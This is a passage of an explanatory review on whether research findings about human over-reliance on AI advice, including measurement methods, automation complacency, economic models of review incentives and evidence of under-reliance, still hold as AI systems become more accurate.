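# Whether findings about human over-reliance on AI hold as AI becomes more capable

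## What over-reliance is and how experiments measure it

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting wrong AI output when the person could have noticed the mistake or done better alone. For example, a programmer over-relies on AI when she accepts suggested code with a security hole she knows how to spot. Under-reliance means rejecting or changing AI output that is right. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), researchers were measuring reliance on automation by the early 1990s, and in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called the two failures "misuse" and "disuse". Studies of AI advice multiplied around 2020, and they typically tested models that predict a single label, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Today's language models write, program and carry out long tasks. It is unsettled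 whether the older findings hold for them, partly because researchers use "over-reliance" for several quantities that may not rise and fall together.

### Reliance, appropriate reliance and trust

*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a literature review for Microsoft, says over-reliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. Appropriate reliance, by similar reasoning, means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is easy to score, but it ignores what the person could have known at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls it outcome-graded reliance and objects with an example. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure of an answer and follows the AI, which happens to be wrong in this rare case. The outcome-graded definition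 counts that as a failure, though any sensible person would have done the same.

Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded definition, on which reliance is appropriate if a person follows the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than she would. But what can be expected depends on the information she has. Someone who knows only the two track records should always follow the better party, so the pair does no better than that party alone. Someone who can also read the particular case may know better, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The definition at the start of this section falls between the two definitions because it requires both a wrong output and a person who had some means of catching it.

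Reliance is a behaviour, and it differs from trust, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, treat as an attitude towards a whole system that builds up over time. They note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A clerk with a long queue may accept suggestions from a system she distrusts, and a confident expert may ignore suggestions from one he trusts. Surveys in which people report more trust in newer chatbots are therefore weak evidence that people accept more errors from them.

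### The advice experiment

In the standard experiment, a participant looks at a case and records an answer, then sees the AI's answer and can keep or change their own. The experimenter already knows the correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used some version of this sequence.

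Researchers record the participant's first answer to identify trials on which she already agreed with the AI. On those trials, her final answer cannot show whether she relied on it, a limit that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states. The first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Researchers score these in two main ways. The older method uses only the AI's answer and the final answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other, which counts only trials on which either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

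The last column of the table gives real counts from a study in which 12 radiologists judged knee MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. The counts come from *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which includes data from this and six other clinical studies.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Scored by final answer | Scored by change of mind | Knee MRI trials |
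|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | appropriate | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | appropriate | 202 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | 11 |
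| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted | 947 |

The measured rate of over-reliance depends heavily on how trials are scored. The AI was wrong on 306 trials, and the radiologist's final answer was also wrong on 103 of them, so the acceptance rate for errors was 34%. But on 82 of those 103 trials, the radiologist had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's advice. The radiologist started with the right answer on 223 of the 306 trials and ended with a wrong one on only 21 of those, or 9%. The 9% figure fits the idea of over-reliance better, since a radiologist who started with the right answer could have done better alone. The 34% figure still captures a real problem, because on those 82 trials the AI confirmed an error that it might have led the radiologist to question.

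*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for the two rates in Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Among trials where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switches to the advice. Among trials where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the first answer. In the knee study, these rates were 16% and 91%. The radiologists mostly kept their own answers, right or wrong, and their larger failure was under-reliance. In another of the seven studies, 21 endoscopists assessed video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. They gave up a right first answer for wrong advice on 36% of the relevant trials, compared with 9% in the knee study. The two systems had fairly similar accuracy, 73% and 80%, so accuracy alone is unlikely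 to explain the gap.

Some experiments show participants the AI's advice without first asking for their own answer. Schoeffer and colleagues defend this one-step design, arguing that many workers are never asked for an independent judgment before they see the AI's, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. However, the design leaves some ambiguity about what caused the final answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Participants followed wrong advice 56% to 65% of the time, depending on how much of the AI's assessment they saw. It is hard to tell how much the advice influenced them, because random guesses between two possible answers would match wrong advice half the time, and the experiment had no group that worked without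 AI.

An agreement rate alone is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if every answer they override is right, to 100%, if every answer they override is wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose the occasions. They define the reliance level as a conditional probability:

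γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always makes the better bet. People over-rely if their γ is higher than the ideal one and under-rely if it is lower. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff, Rm the best payoff open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did, and B what the participants actually earned. Then R − Rm is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and Rm − B is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that a combination of person and AI could gain over the better of the two.)

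The split explains how teams in the older literature that did worse than the AI alone could seem to under-rely on it, even though most of their mistakes came from accepting its errors. The knee study shows a slight version of the same pattern. The radiologists accepted a third of the AI's errors, yet they followed it in only 67 of the 507 disagreements. Following it every time would have given 284 right answers in those disagreements instead of 248. The distinction also matters more as AI improves. If someone accepts nearly everything from a system that is right far more often than she is, her reliance level may well be right, and the errors she accepts are then failures of discrimination. Telling her to rely on the system less would probably make her results worse.

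### The error profile

How people use advice depends partly on the errors they encounter. A system's error profile is how often it errs, on which cases, how easy the errors are to notice, and how serious their consequences are. Two systems with the same accuracy err equally often but can differ in the other three respects.

How often an AI fails and which tasks it fails on usually change together from one model to the next, which makes their effects hard to separate. Anthis, Cha and colleagues varied the two independently in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. The failures were seeded errors, meaning mistakes that experimenters place in AI output on purpose. Participants then bid for the chance to use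 the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Failures on easy diagrams did lower participants' stated expectations of AI, so here too attitudes changed without a clear change in behaviour. The bids measure willingness to use a tool, though, and participants in this experiment did not have to catch any mistakes.

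Which inputs a system gets wrong may matter more over longer use. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes how users form a sense of which inputs they can trust a system on. An update can raise overall accuracy and still introduce errors on those inputs, which users have stopped checking.

How easily people can spot an AI's error depends on the output and on what accompanies it. In Fok and Weld's maze example, if an AI says only that a path to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly see whether it runs through a wall. Highlighted words in a film review don't allow this kind of check, because the AI can highlight genuine phrases and still reach the wrong verdict. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, language models also make errors harder to spot because they present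 invented facts in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones.

The harm an error causes is the part that experiments most often leave out, since a simple accuracy score treats every error alike. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs for this reason. Potential harm can also change how much people rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely when a mistake would hurt them, such as an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are labelling the mood of a tweet.

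In most laboratory studies, the experimenter sets at least part of the AI's error profile. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI. Mishra and colleagues used a real model and its real mistakes, but fixed its accuracy at 75% by picking three right answers for every wrong one. So even when a study's title names a recent model, participants may not have encountered a recent model's error profile.

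### Three measures that can disagree

In an invented example, an organisation replaces an older AI with a newer one and gives each the same 1,000 cases. Accuracy rises from 70% to 95%. Staff get used to good answers and check less, so the share of errors they accept rises from 60% to 90%. The remaining errors are also the serious ones, and each does five times as much harm as an error did before.

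| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in 1,000 cases | 300 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate on errors | 60% | 90% |
| Accepted errors | 180 | 45 |
| Cost of each accepted error | 1 unit | 5 units |
| Total loss | 180 units | 225 units |

Over-reliance is much worse when measured by the acceptance rate and a quarter worse when measured by total loss, but the number of accepted errors has fallen by three quarters. These results all come from the same staff and the same two systems, so the claim that "over-reliance got worse" is unclear unless it names the measure.

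Total loss equals cases × error rate × acceptance rate × loss per accepted error. In the example, wrong outputs fell sixfold, while an acceptance rate that starts at 60% can rise by a factor of 1.67 at most, to 100%. Carelessness alone therefore could not have brought the number of accepted errors back to 180. The total loss rises only if the loss per accepted error grows more than fourfold. Acceptance rates can't show whether the remaining errors of better systems cause losses that much larger, so this has to be measured separately.

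The example also leaves out false overrides, in which a person replaces a right AI answer with a wrong one. These can outnumber the errors that people catch. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so every group did worse than the 75% it would have reached by always agreeing with the AI. The number of AI errors people accept therefore doesn't show whether they add anything to an AI that is better than they are.

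Each of these measures requires the true answers, so researchers can compute it only afterwards, for the system they tested. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that little is known about how stable such team measures remain when the AI changes. The central question is what must stay the same for a result from one model to hold for the next. If people's acceptance of AI answers depends mainly on how visible the errors are, an old figure stops applying once a new model makes errors that are harder to notice, even at the same accuracy. If acceptance depends mainly on the arrangement, in which the AI recommends and a person decides each case, the figure might hold for several generations of models and then stop applying when the same model starts writing directly into the person's document.

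## The view that better AI makes over-reliance worse

On one view, people check an AI's work because it might be wrong, so they have less reason to check as models improve and make fewer errors. Some who hold this view claim only that people accept a larger share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer. Others go further and claim that a person can get worse results with a better AI than with a poorer one. If either claim is right, experiments on weak systems may understate over-reliance on strong ones.

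### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers in these settings automated what they could and left the operator with the rest, which was mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

People are bad at monitoring a display where little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators are bad at monitoring a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people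 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's other objection would apply even to an operator who never tired. The plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then gave the operator what she called the impossible task of making sure it was doing the job well. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. When the two disagree, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should take priority, since the plant chose to replace it.

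Successful automation also makes the operator's job harder, because someone who rarely has to take over gets little practice at it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The half-hour limit does not apply well to much present-day work with AI, because a lawyer reading an AI's draft constantly sees something new, unlike an operator watching a steady dial. The objection about checking a better performer does apply well. But not all of Bainbridge's examples suggest over-reliance. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. In a 1980 study she cited, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30*, a later review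 of three fields that depend on technology, found that the ironies remained even though reliability and speed had improved. This is evidence that the problem persists, but it does not show that the problem grows.

### Complacency as a problem of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency is checking a system less when it has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated aid, which leads people to miss problems the aid did not flag or to follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

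They argue that complacency arises when a person has several things to do and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task would likely get less of it because it seems to need the least, and each unchecked case that turns out well gives her no reason to check the next. They found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either.

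This supports the view that better AI makes over-reliance worse, but only under some conditions. How much people check a system depends on their own traits and the situation as well as the system's reliability, so a better system should reduce checking most when people have other work to do. Someone with a single task and plenty of time might stay alert even with a very good system.

The best-known cases come from driving. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and reported getting so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The first fatal US crash involving the system happened within weeks. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly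 a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. These cases show drivers' attention lapsing under a system that seemed to work, but crash investigations have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the same drivers would have crashed less with a worse system.

### Dell'Acqua's model

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell’Acqua, 2022) proves that better AI makes over-reliance worse, under assumptions that matter a good deal. The paper models a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good or bad. An AI gives the recruiter a signal s between 0 and 1, with precision a. For a good candidate, the signal has density a·sᵃ⁻¹, so high signals are more likely. For a bad candidate, the density is a·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹. At a = 1, every signal is equally likely for both, so the AI is useless. As a grows without limit, the signal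 comes to distinguish good candidates from bad ones perfectly.

If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one is good:

P(good | s) = sᵃ⁻¹ / [sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Checking the candidate herself always reveals the truth but reduces her payoff by C, leaving her with 1 − C. If she follows the AI instead, her expected payoff is the probability, given its signal, that the decision is right. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, she does better to follow the AI without checking.

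Let t be the signal at which that probability equals C. Solving for it gives

t / (1 − t) = [C / (1 − C)]^(1/(a−1))

The recruiter makes a mistake when a good candidate's signal falls below t or a bad candidate's rises above 1 − t. Each has probability tᵃ, so the recruiter and AI together have an error rate of tᵃ. The AI alone errs with probability (1/2)ᵃ, and the recruiter checks a share (1 − t)ᵃ − tᵃ of cases. For example, if C = 0.2 and a = 2, then t is 0.2, so she checks 0.8² − 0.2² = 60% of cases and the pair errs on 0.2² = 4%.

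| Precision a | AI alone is right | Cases checked | AI errors accepted | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 90% | 4% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 60% | 16% | 96.0% |
| 2.35 | 80.4% | 44% | 22% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 30% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 6% | 39% | 98.8% |

Between a = 2 and a = 3 the AI's errors halve, from 25% to 12.5%, but the pair's errors fall only from 4% to 3.7%, because reduced checking offsets nearly all of the improvement. Further up the table, better AI makes the pair less accurate. The pair is right 98.6% of the time with an AI that is 65% accurate and 95.6% of the time with one that is 80% accurate. Dell'Acqua proves that joint accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision. The recruiter checks everything when the AI is useless and has no need to check when it is perfect, but some errors get through at any precision in between. In a field experiment with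 181 recruiters, Dell'Acqua also found that those with the better of two imperfect AIs made less accurate decisions.

Joint accuracy recovers as the AI nears perfection, though this side of the U is quoted less often. With C = 0.2, every improvement in the AI beyond about 80% accuracy raises joint accuracy. The low point depends on the cost of checking. At C = 0.05, it comes when the AI is about 89% accurate, but the pair is still right 99.3% of the time. The acceptance rate on errors rises throughout the table, so the model supports the cautious claim at every level of AI accuracy, but supports the bolder claim only up to the low point.

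The shape of the curve also depends on the assumption that checking always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua notes that with imperfect checking the curve would look like a J. Suppose a recruiter who checks is right 90% of the time, with the effort of checking still set at 0.2. With a useless AI, the pair is right 90% of the time. Their accuracy dips to about 86% when the AI is 69% accurate, passes 90% again when the AI reaches about 83%, and rises to 97.9% when the AI is 96.9% accurate. The harm is then limited to a small drop in accuracy with weak systems, and a strong AI raises the pair's accuracy well above the recruiter's original 90%.

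Another assumption, which favours the AI, is that the recruiter can see how doubtful each case is and so saves her effort for the cases where errors cluster. Suppose instead that the AI gave only a verdict, with the same apparent certainty every time, and that checking was again perfect. She would check every case while the AI was less than 80% accurate and none once it was more accurate than that. Joint accuracy would fall from 100% to 80% as the AI passed that threshold, and from there the pair would do exactly as well as the AI alone. Holders of the view can reasonably say that a chatbot's fluent errors are closer to this case than to Dell'Acqua's.

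### Rational neglect and mistaken trust

The recruiter in this model makes no mistake by her own standards. Her payoff, after subtracting the effort of checking, rises from 0.84 to 0.91 to 0.98 as a goes from 2 to 3 to 5. An employer or a candidate who cares more about accuracy than about her effort is worse off. Whether better AI has made things worse therefore depends partly on whether saving her effort counts as a benefit.

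In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides her limited capacity between taking more care over each project and completing more projects. When she judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always raises total output, because she puts the effort it frees into further projects. When she overestimates the AI, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range of capability, improving the AI lowers total output. When she underestimates it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

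Dell'Acqua's formulas illustrate how misjudging the AI affects accuracy. With C = 0.2 and an AI with a = 3, a recruiter who believes that a is 5 checks 13% of cases when she should check 26%, and joint accuracy drops from 96.3% to 92.9%. If she instead treats an AI with a = 5 as if a were 3, accuracy rises from 98.8% to 99.6%. Dell'Acqua proves that such distrust can never lower accuracy in the model, but the proof again assumes perfect checking. In practice, distrust can also lead people to override correct AI recommendations.

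Qi and Wang's result is also theoretical, and it makes the dispute depend on whether people's estimates of AI keep pace with its real ability. If they do, better AI should help overall. One reason to doubt that they will is that Kahn and colleagues found that drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable.

### The contracting paradox

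An employer who wants more checking than the worker would choose has to pay for it. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue, according to the school's summary, that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers must spend effort on outputs that are almost always right.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result in a framework that makes the reason easy to see. The AI errs with probability p. A reviewer who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share q(e) of the errors at a personal cost c(e). The employer cannot observe effort and pays an amount R for each output that turns out right. The reviewer works harder until the extra pay she can expect equals the extra cost:

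R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

With the simple forms q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, this becomes R = e/p. Getting a reviewer to catch 80% of errors requires a payment of 8 per right output when the AI errs on 10% of cases, 80 when it errs on 1%, and 800 when it errs on 0.1%. Her effort cost is 0.32 per case at all three error rates. The payment rises because pay for right answers mostly rewards the AI's work. When the AI errs on 1% of cases, an idle reviewer hands in right answers 99% of the time and a diligent one 99.8%, so the payment must be very large to make the 0.8-point difference worth her effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe the same free-riding in investment projects, where better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks.

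A more reliable AI also leaves the reviewer fewer errors to catch. In the same example, if the employer would otherwise pay nothing for review, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors is worth hiring at a 10% error rate only if each error costs the employer about 100 or more. At a 1% error rate, each error must cost about 10,000 or more. Wharton lists three ways a rational firm might respond: hold back on advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already shown in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an employer who wants human effort may invest less in the AI's reliability. Relying on the AI alone may be the sensible choice when errors cost little enough, and the case for deferring to better AI starts from this point.

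### Paying for attention another way

Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem, including rules that use random spot checks or comparisons with other reviewers. The severity depends on the rule. If pay is proportional to right answers, it must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. For more complex rules and a reviewer indifferent to risk, the minimum they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold and its logarithm triples.

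Their framework also assumes that pay can't be negative. A fine of 80 for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as much as a payment of 80 for each right output, and a diligent reviewer would seldom have to pay it. Few people would accept such a job, but legal liability can work in a similar way. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*) conclude from a theoretical model that making the operators of an AI system liable for its errors can be desirable only if the liability gets them to monitor the system.

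Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. In a small random share ρ of cases, the employer knows the right answer, makes the AI give a wrong one, and pays the reviewer a bonus b for catching the error. With the same simple forms as before, a reviewer indifferent to risk chooses e = ρ × b, which does not depend on the AI's own error rate. If 5% of cases are plants and the bonus is 16, she catches 80% of errors at an expected cost of 0.64 per case, however good the AI becomes. Yin and colleagues calculated that their full method, which also chooses which cases to send to people, would cut the budget for some statistical estimates by 70% to 80%. They used real survey and protein data but assumed that workers respond as the theory requires, so the savings are not evidence about how reviewers behave.

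Bainbridge considered a similar idea for control rooms, artificially raising the rate of computer failure, but rejected it because she thought the operator would stop trusting the system. If 5% of cases are planted errors and the AI itself errs on 1%, about five in six of the errors a reviewer sees would be planted. Yin and colleagues suggest planting genuine past mistakes so that reviewers cannot tell them from ordinary cases, but the failure rate would still be inflated. Attention may also respond to money less than their equations imply. If lapses come from competing tasks, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, a bonus might help less than a lighter workload.

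Other proposals try to reduce how much people have to check or make checking easier. Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs about the AI, which helps most when they overestimate it, or charging workers part of the cost of using it so that they take more care over each project. Cachon argues, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. This holds in Dell'Acqua's model, where, at a = 3, reducing the effort of checking from 0.2 to 0.05 raises joint accuracy from 96.3% to 99.4%. Bastani and Cachon also favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people who know where it fails can concentrate their effort there. An employer who follows that advice might reasonably choose a system that errs more often, but predictably, over one whose rarer errors could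 occur on any task.

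## The view that the findings reflect the AI of their time

On another view, many findings about over-reliance reflect the AI that researchers used more than they reflect people. Participants worked with systems that were often wrong, and when they believed a wrong answer, researchers counted it as over-reliance. If an AI is nearly always right, the same trust usually leads to the right answer, and ignoring the AI may be the worse mistake.

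### Experiments that needed a fallible AI

Researchers often chose a mediocre AI on purpose. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether people and AI could do better together than either alone. In the earlier experiments they surveyed, the AI was usually so much more accurate than people that they could add little. In one, people judging whether reviews were deceptive were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI advice, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore measured how well people did unaided, then picked test items on which their AI did about equally well. The AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews they chose, compared with 87% for people in a pilot, and on 65% of the law-school admission questions, compared with 67%. For the reviews, they also paid an extra bonus to people who got more than 90% right,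 which nobody could earn by always agreeing with the AI.

The design suited their question, but it excluded the case in which following the AI is the best policy, so their best-known result may not apply there. They found that explanations often made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled. An AI that is 84% accurate gives about five right answers for each wrong one, while an AI that is 97% accurate gives about 32. If explanations swayed people in the same way with the better AI, the gains would far outweigh the losses.

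Other experiments used similar or lower accuracies. The AI was right 66% of the time in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), and 71% or 64% of the time in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), depending on the version. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) used a simulated AI that made eight suggestions, of which five were the best option, two were second-rate and one was the worst. The researchers scored this as 75% accuracy, citing earlier work that had done the same. Participants got no feedback and no information about the AI's accuracy, so they had little chance to learn how much to rely on it.

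Experiments on over-reliance need an AI that errs often enough for researchers to see how people respond to its mistakes. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* each saw 30 cases, about ten of them with wrong recommendations. If the AI had been right 97% of the time, they would have seen about one, and showing them ten would have taken more than 300 cases per person. But an accuracy low enough to make an experiment practical can quickly stop being typical of AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that on a test of graduate-level science questions built in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%, and that models passed the experts within about a year. They also caution that the largest meta-analysis of human-AI teams mostly pools experiments from before today's language models, often with simple classifiers.

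### When checking pays

Simple arithmetic shows when it makes sense to accept an AI's answers unchecked. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. If the AI is wrong, a person who checks fixes the error with probability d. If the AI is right, she wrongly overrides it with probability f. A wrong final answer costs L, and the check itself costs c. On average, checking saves (1 − a)dL by fixing errors, loses afL through false overrides, and uses up c. It pays only if

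(1 − a)dL − afL − c > 0

If a reviewer fixes half of the AI's errors and makes one right answer in 20 wrong, then d = 0.5 and f = 0.05. With L = 20 and c = 1, a check is worth 2.5 − 0.75 − 1 = +0.75 when the AI is right 75% of the time, but 0.3 − 0.97 − 1 = −1.67 when it is right 97% of the time. Checking everything would raise the weaker AI's accuracy from 75% to about 84%, but lower the stronger one's from 97% to about 94%. For this reviewer, checking is no longer worthwhile once the AI is right about 82% of the time.

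Higher stakes don't rescue the check at 97%. L multiplies both the errors she fixes and the ones she introduces, so if she introduces more than she fixes, raising L only makes the loss bigger. For any stake to be high enough, the following must hold:

d / f > a / (1 − a)

An AI that is 97% accurate gives about 32 right answers for every wrong one. A reviewer who fixes half of its errors will still lower overall accuracy if she also changes more than about one in 65 of its right answers to wrong ones. At 99% accuracy, the limit is one in 198.

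Models in which better AI leads to harmful neglect often leave out f, the chance that a reviewer spoils a right answer. In Dell'Acqua's basic model, checking always reveals the truth, and in the framework of Yin and colleagues, a reviewer catches errors but never creates any. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) likewise assume that a worker redoes the AI's task only after detecting a real error. If f is zero and the reviewer still fixes half of the errors, checking a 97%-accurate AI is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer costs more than about 67 times as much as a check. Whether high stakes justify reviewing a strong AI therefore depends heavily on f.

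They do so fairly often. The table gives rough values of d and f from three experiments. Two were described earlier, one with radiologists who read knee scans and one with people who judged used-car prices. The third is from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, and its figures come partly from a single condition.

| Experiment | AI accuracy (a) | AI errors put right (d) | Right answers spoiled (f) | d/f | Ratio needed |
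|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Used-car prices | 75% | 39% | 28% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Predicted outcomes | 67% | 29% | 18% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

In all three, the ratio falls short even though the AI was far less accurate than 97%. The rates describe people's final answers, not deliberate checks, so a careful reviewer might do better. People can pass the test under good conditions. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89% accuracy with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Beating that AI requires a ratio above 5.25, and beating a 97%-accurate AI would require a ratio about six times that minimum.

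### Losses from rejecting good advice

If checking a strong AI can lower accuracy, under-reliance may be the larger problem. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, argues that the main question is now what happens when the AI is right and the person disagrees, rather than what happens when the AI is wrong. It cites a study of lung scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI 80%. It says people under-rely on AI because they want to contribute something, underestimate how good the AI is and trust human judgment more. It still rejects removing people from decisions, partly because that would give up any chance of people and AI doing better together.

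Some experiments support the claim that people underestimate AI. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants were right 64% of the time with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time, so they would have scored 16 percentage points higher by always agreeing with it. They guessed that it got about 5.8 answers in ten right and thought they could outperform it. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that only 14 of 200 participants beat the average accuracy of the AI advising them. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 people look for financial fraud with a system that highlighted important information. Those who knew it was 100% reliable followed it systematically, but those told it was 90% or 80% reliable did not. With about nine people in each group, that result is suggestive at best.

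Guo and colleagues reanalysed older experiments to measure how much payoff participants lost. In the deceptive-review data, participants would have done better in every condition by always following the AI. In Bansal and colleagues' law-school data, participants followed the AI somewhat more than an ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their payoff very little. They lost far more by following it on the wrong occasions. So even where participants over-relied on the AI, persuading them to rely on it less would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

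Claims of complacency raise a related problem because they need a standard for how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated an optimal pattern of checking for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. People with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit well with growing complacency. However, the model's optimal pattern did not depend on the automation's reliability, so it does not support the idea that people should check a better system less.

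Researchers have studied cases where people reject good AI advice less often than cases where they accept bad advice, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that rejecting good advice can do as much harm. Over-reliance could therefore look like the dominant problem because researchers test for it more often.

### The "I don't know" study

Constantin (July 2026) reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The numbers come from five experiments with 3,132 people that Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animation, and could always decline to answer. The 44% and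 3% figures come from one experiment. The accuracy figures, 27.5% and 9.2%, pool three others and count only participants who had no money at stake.

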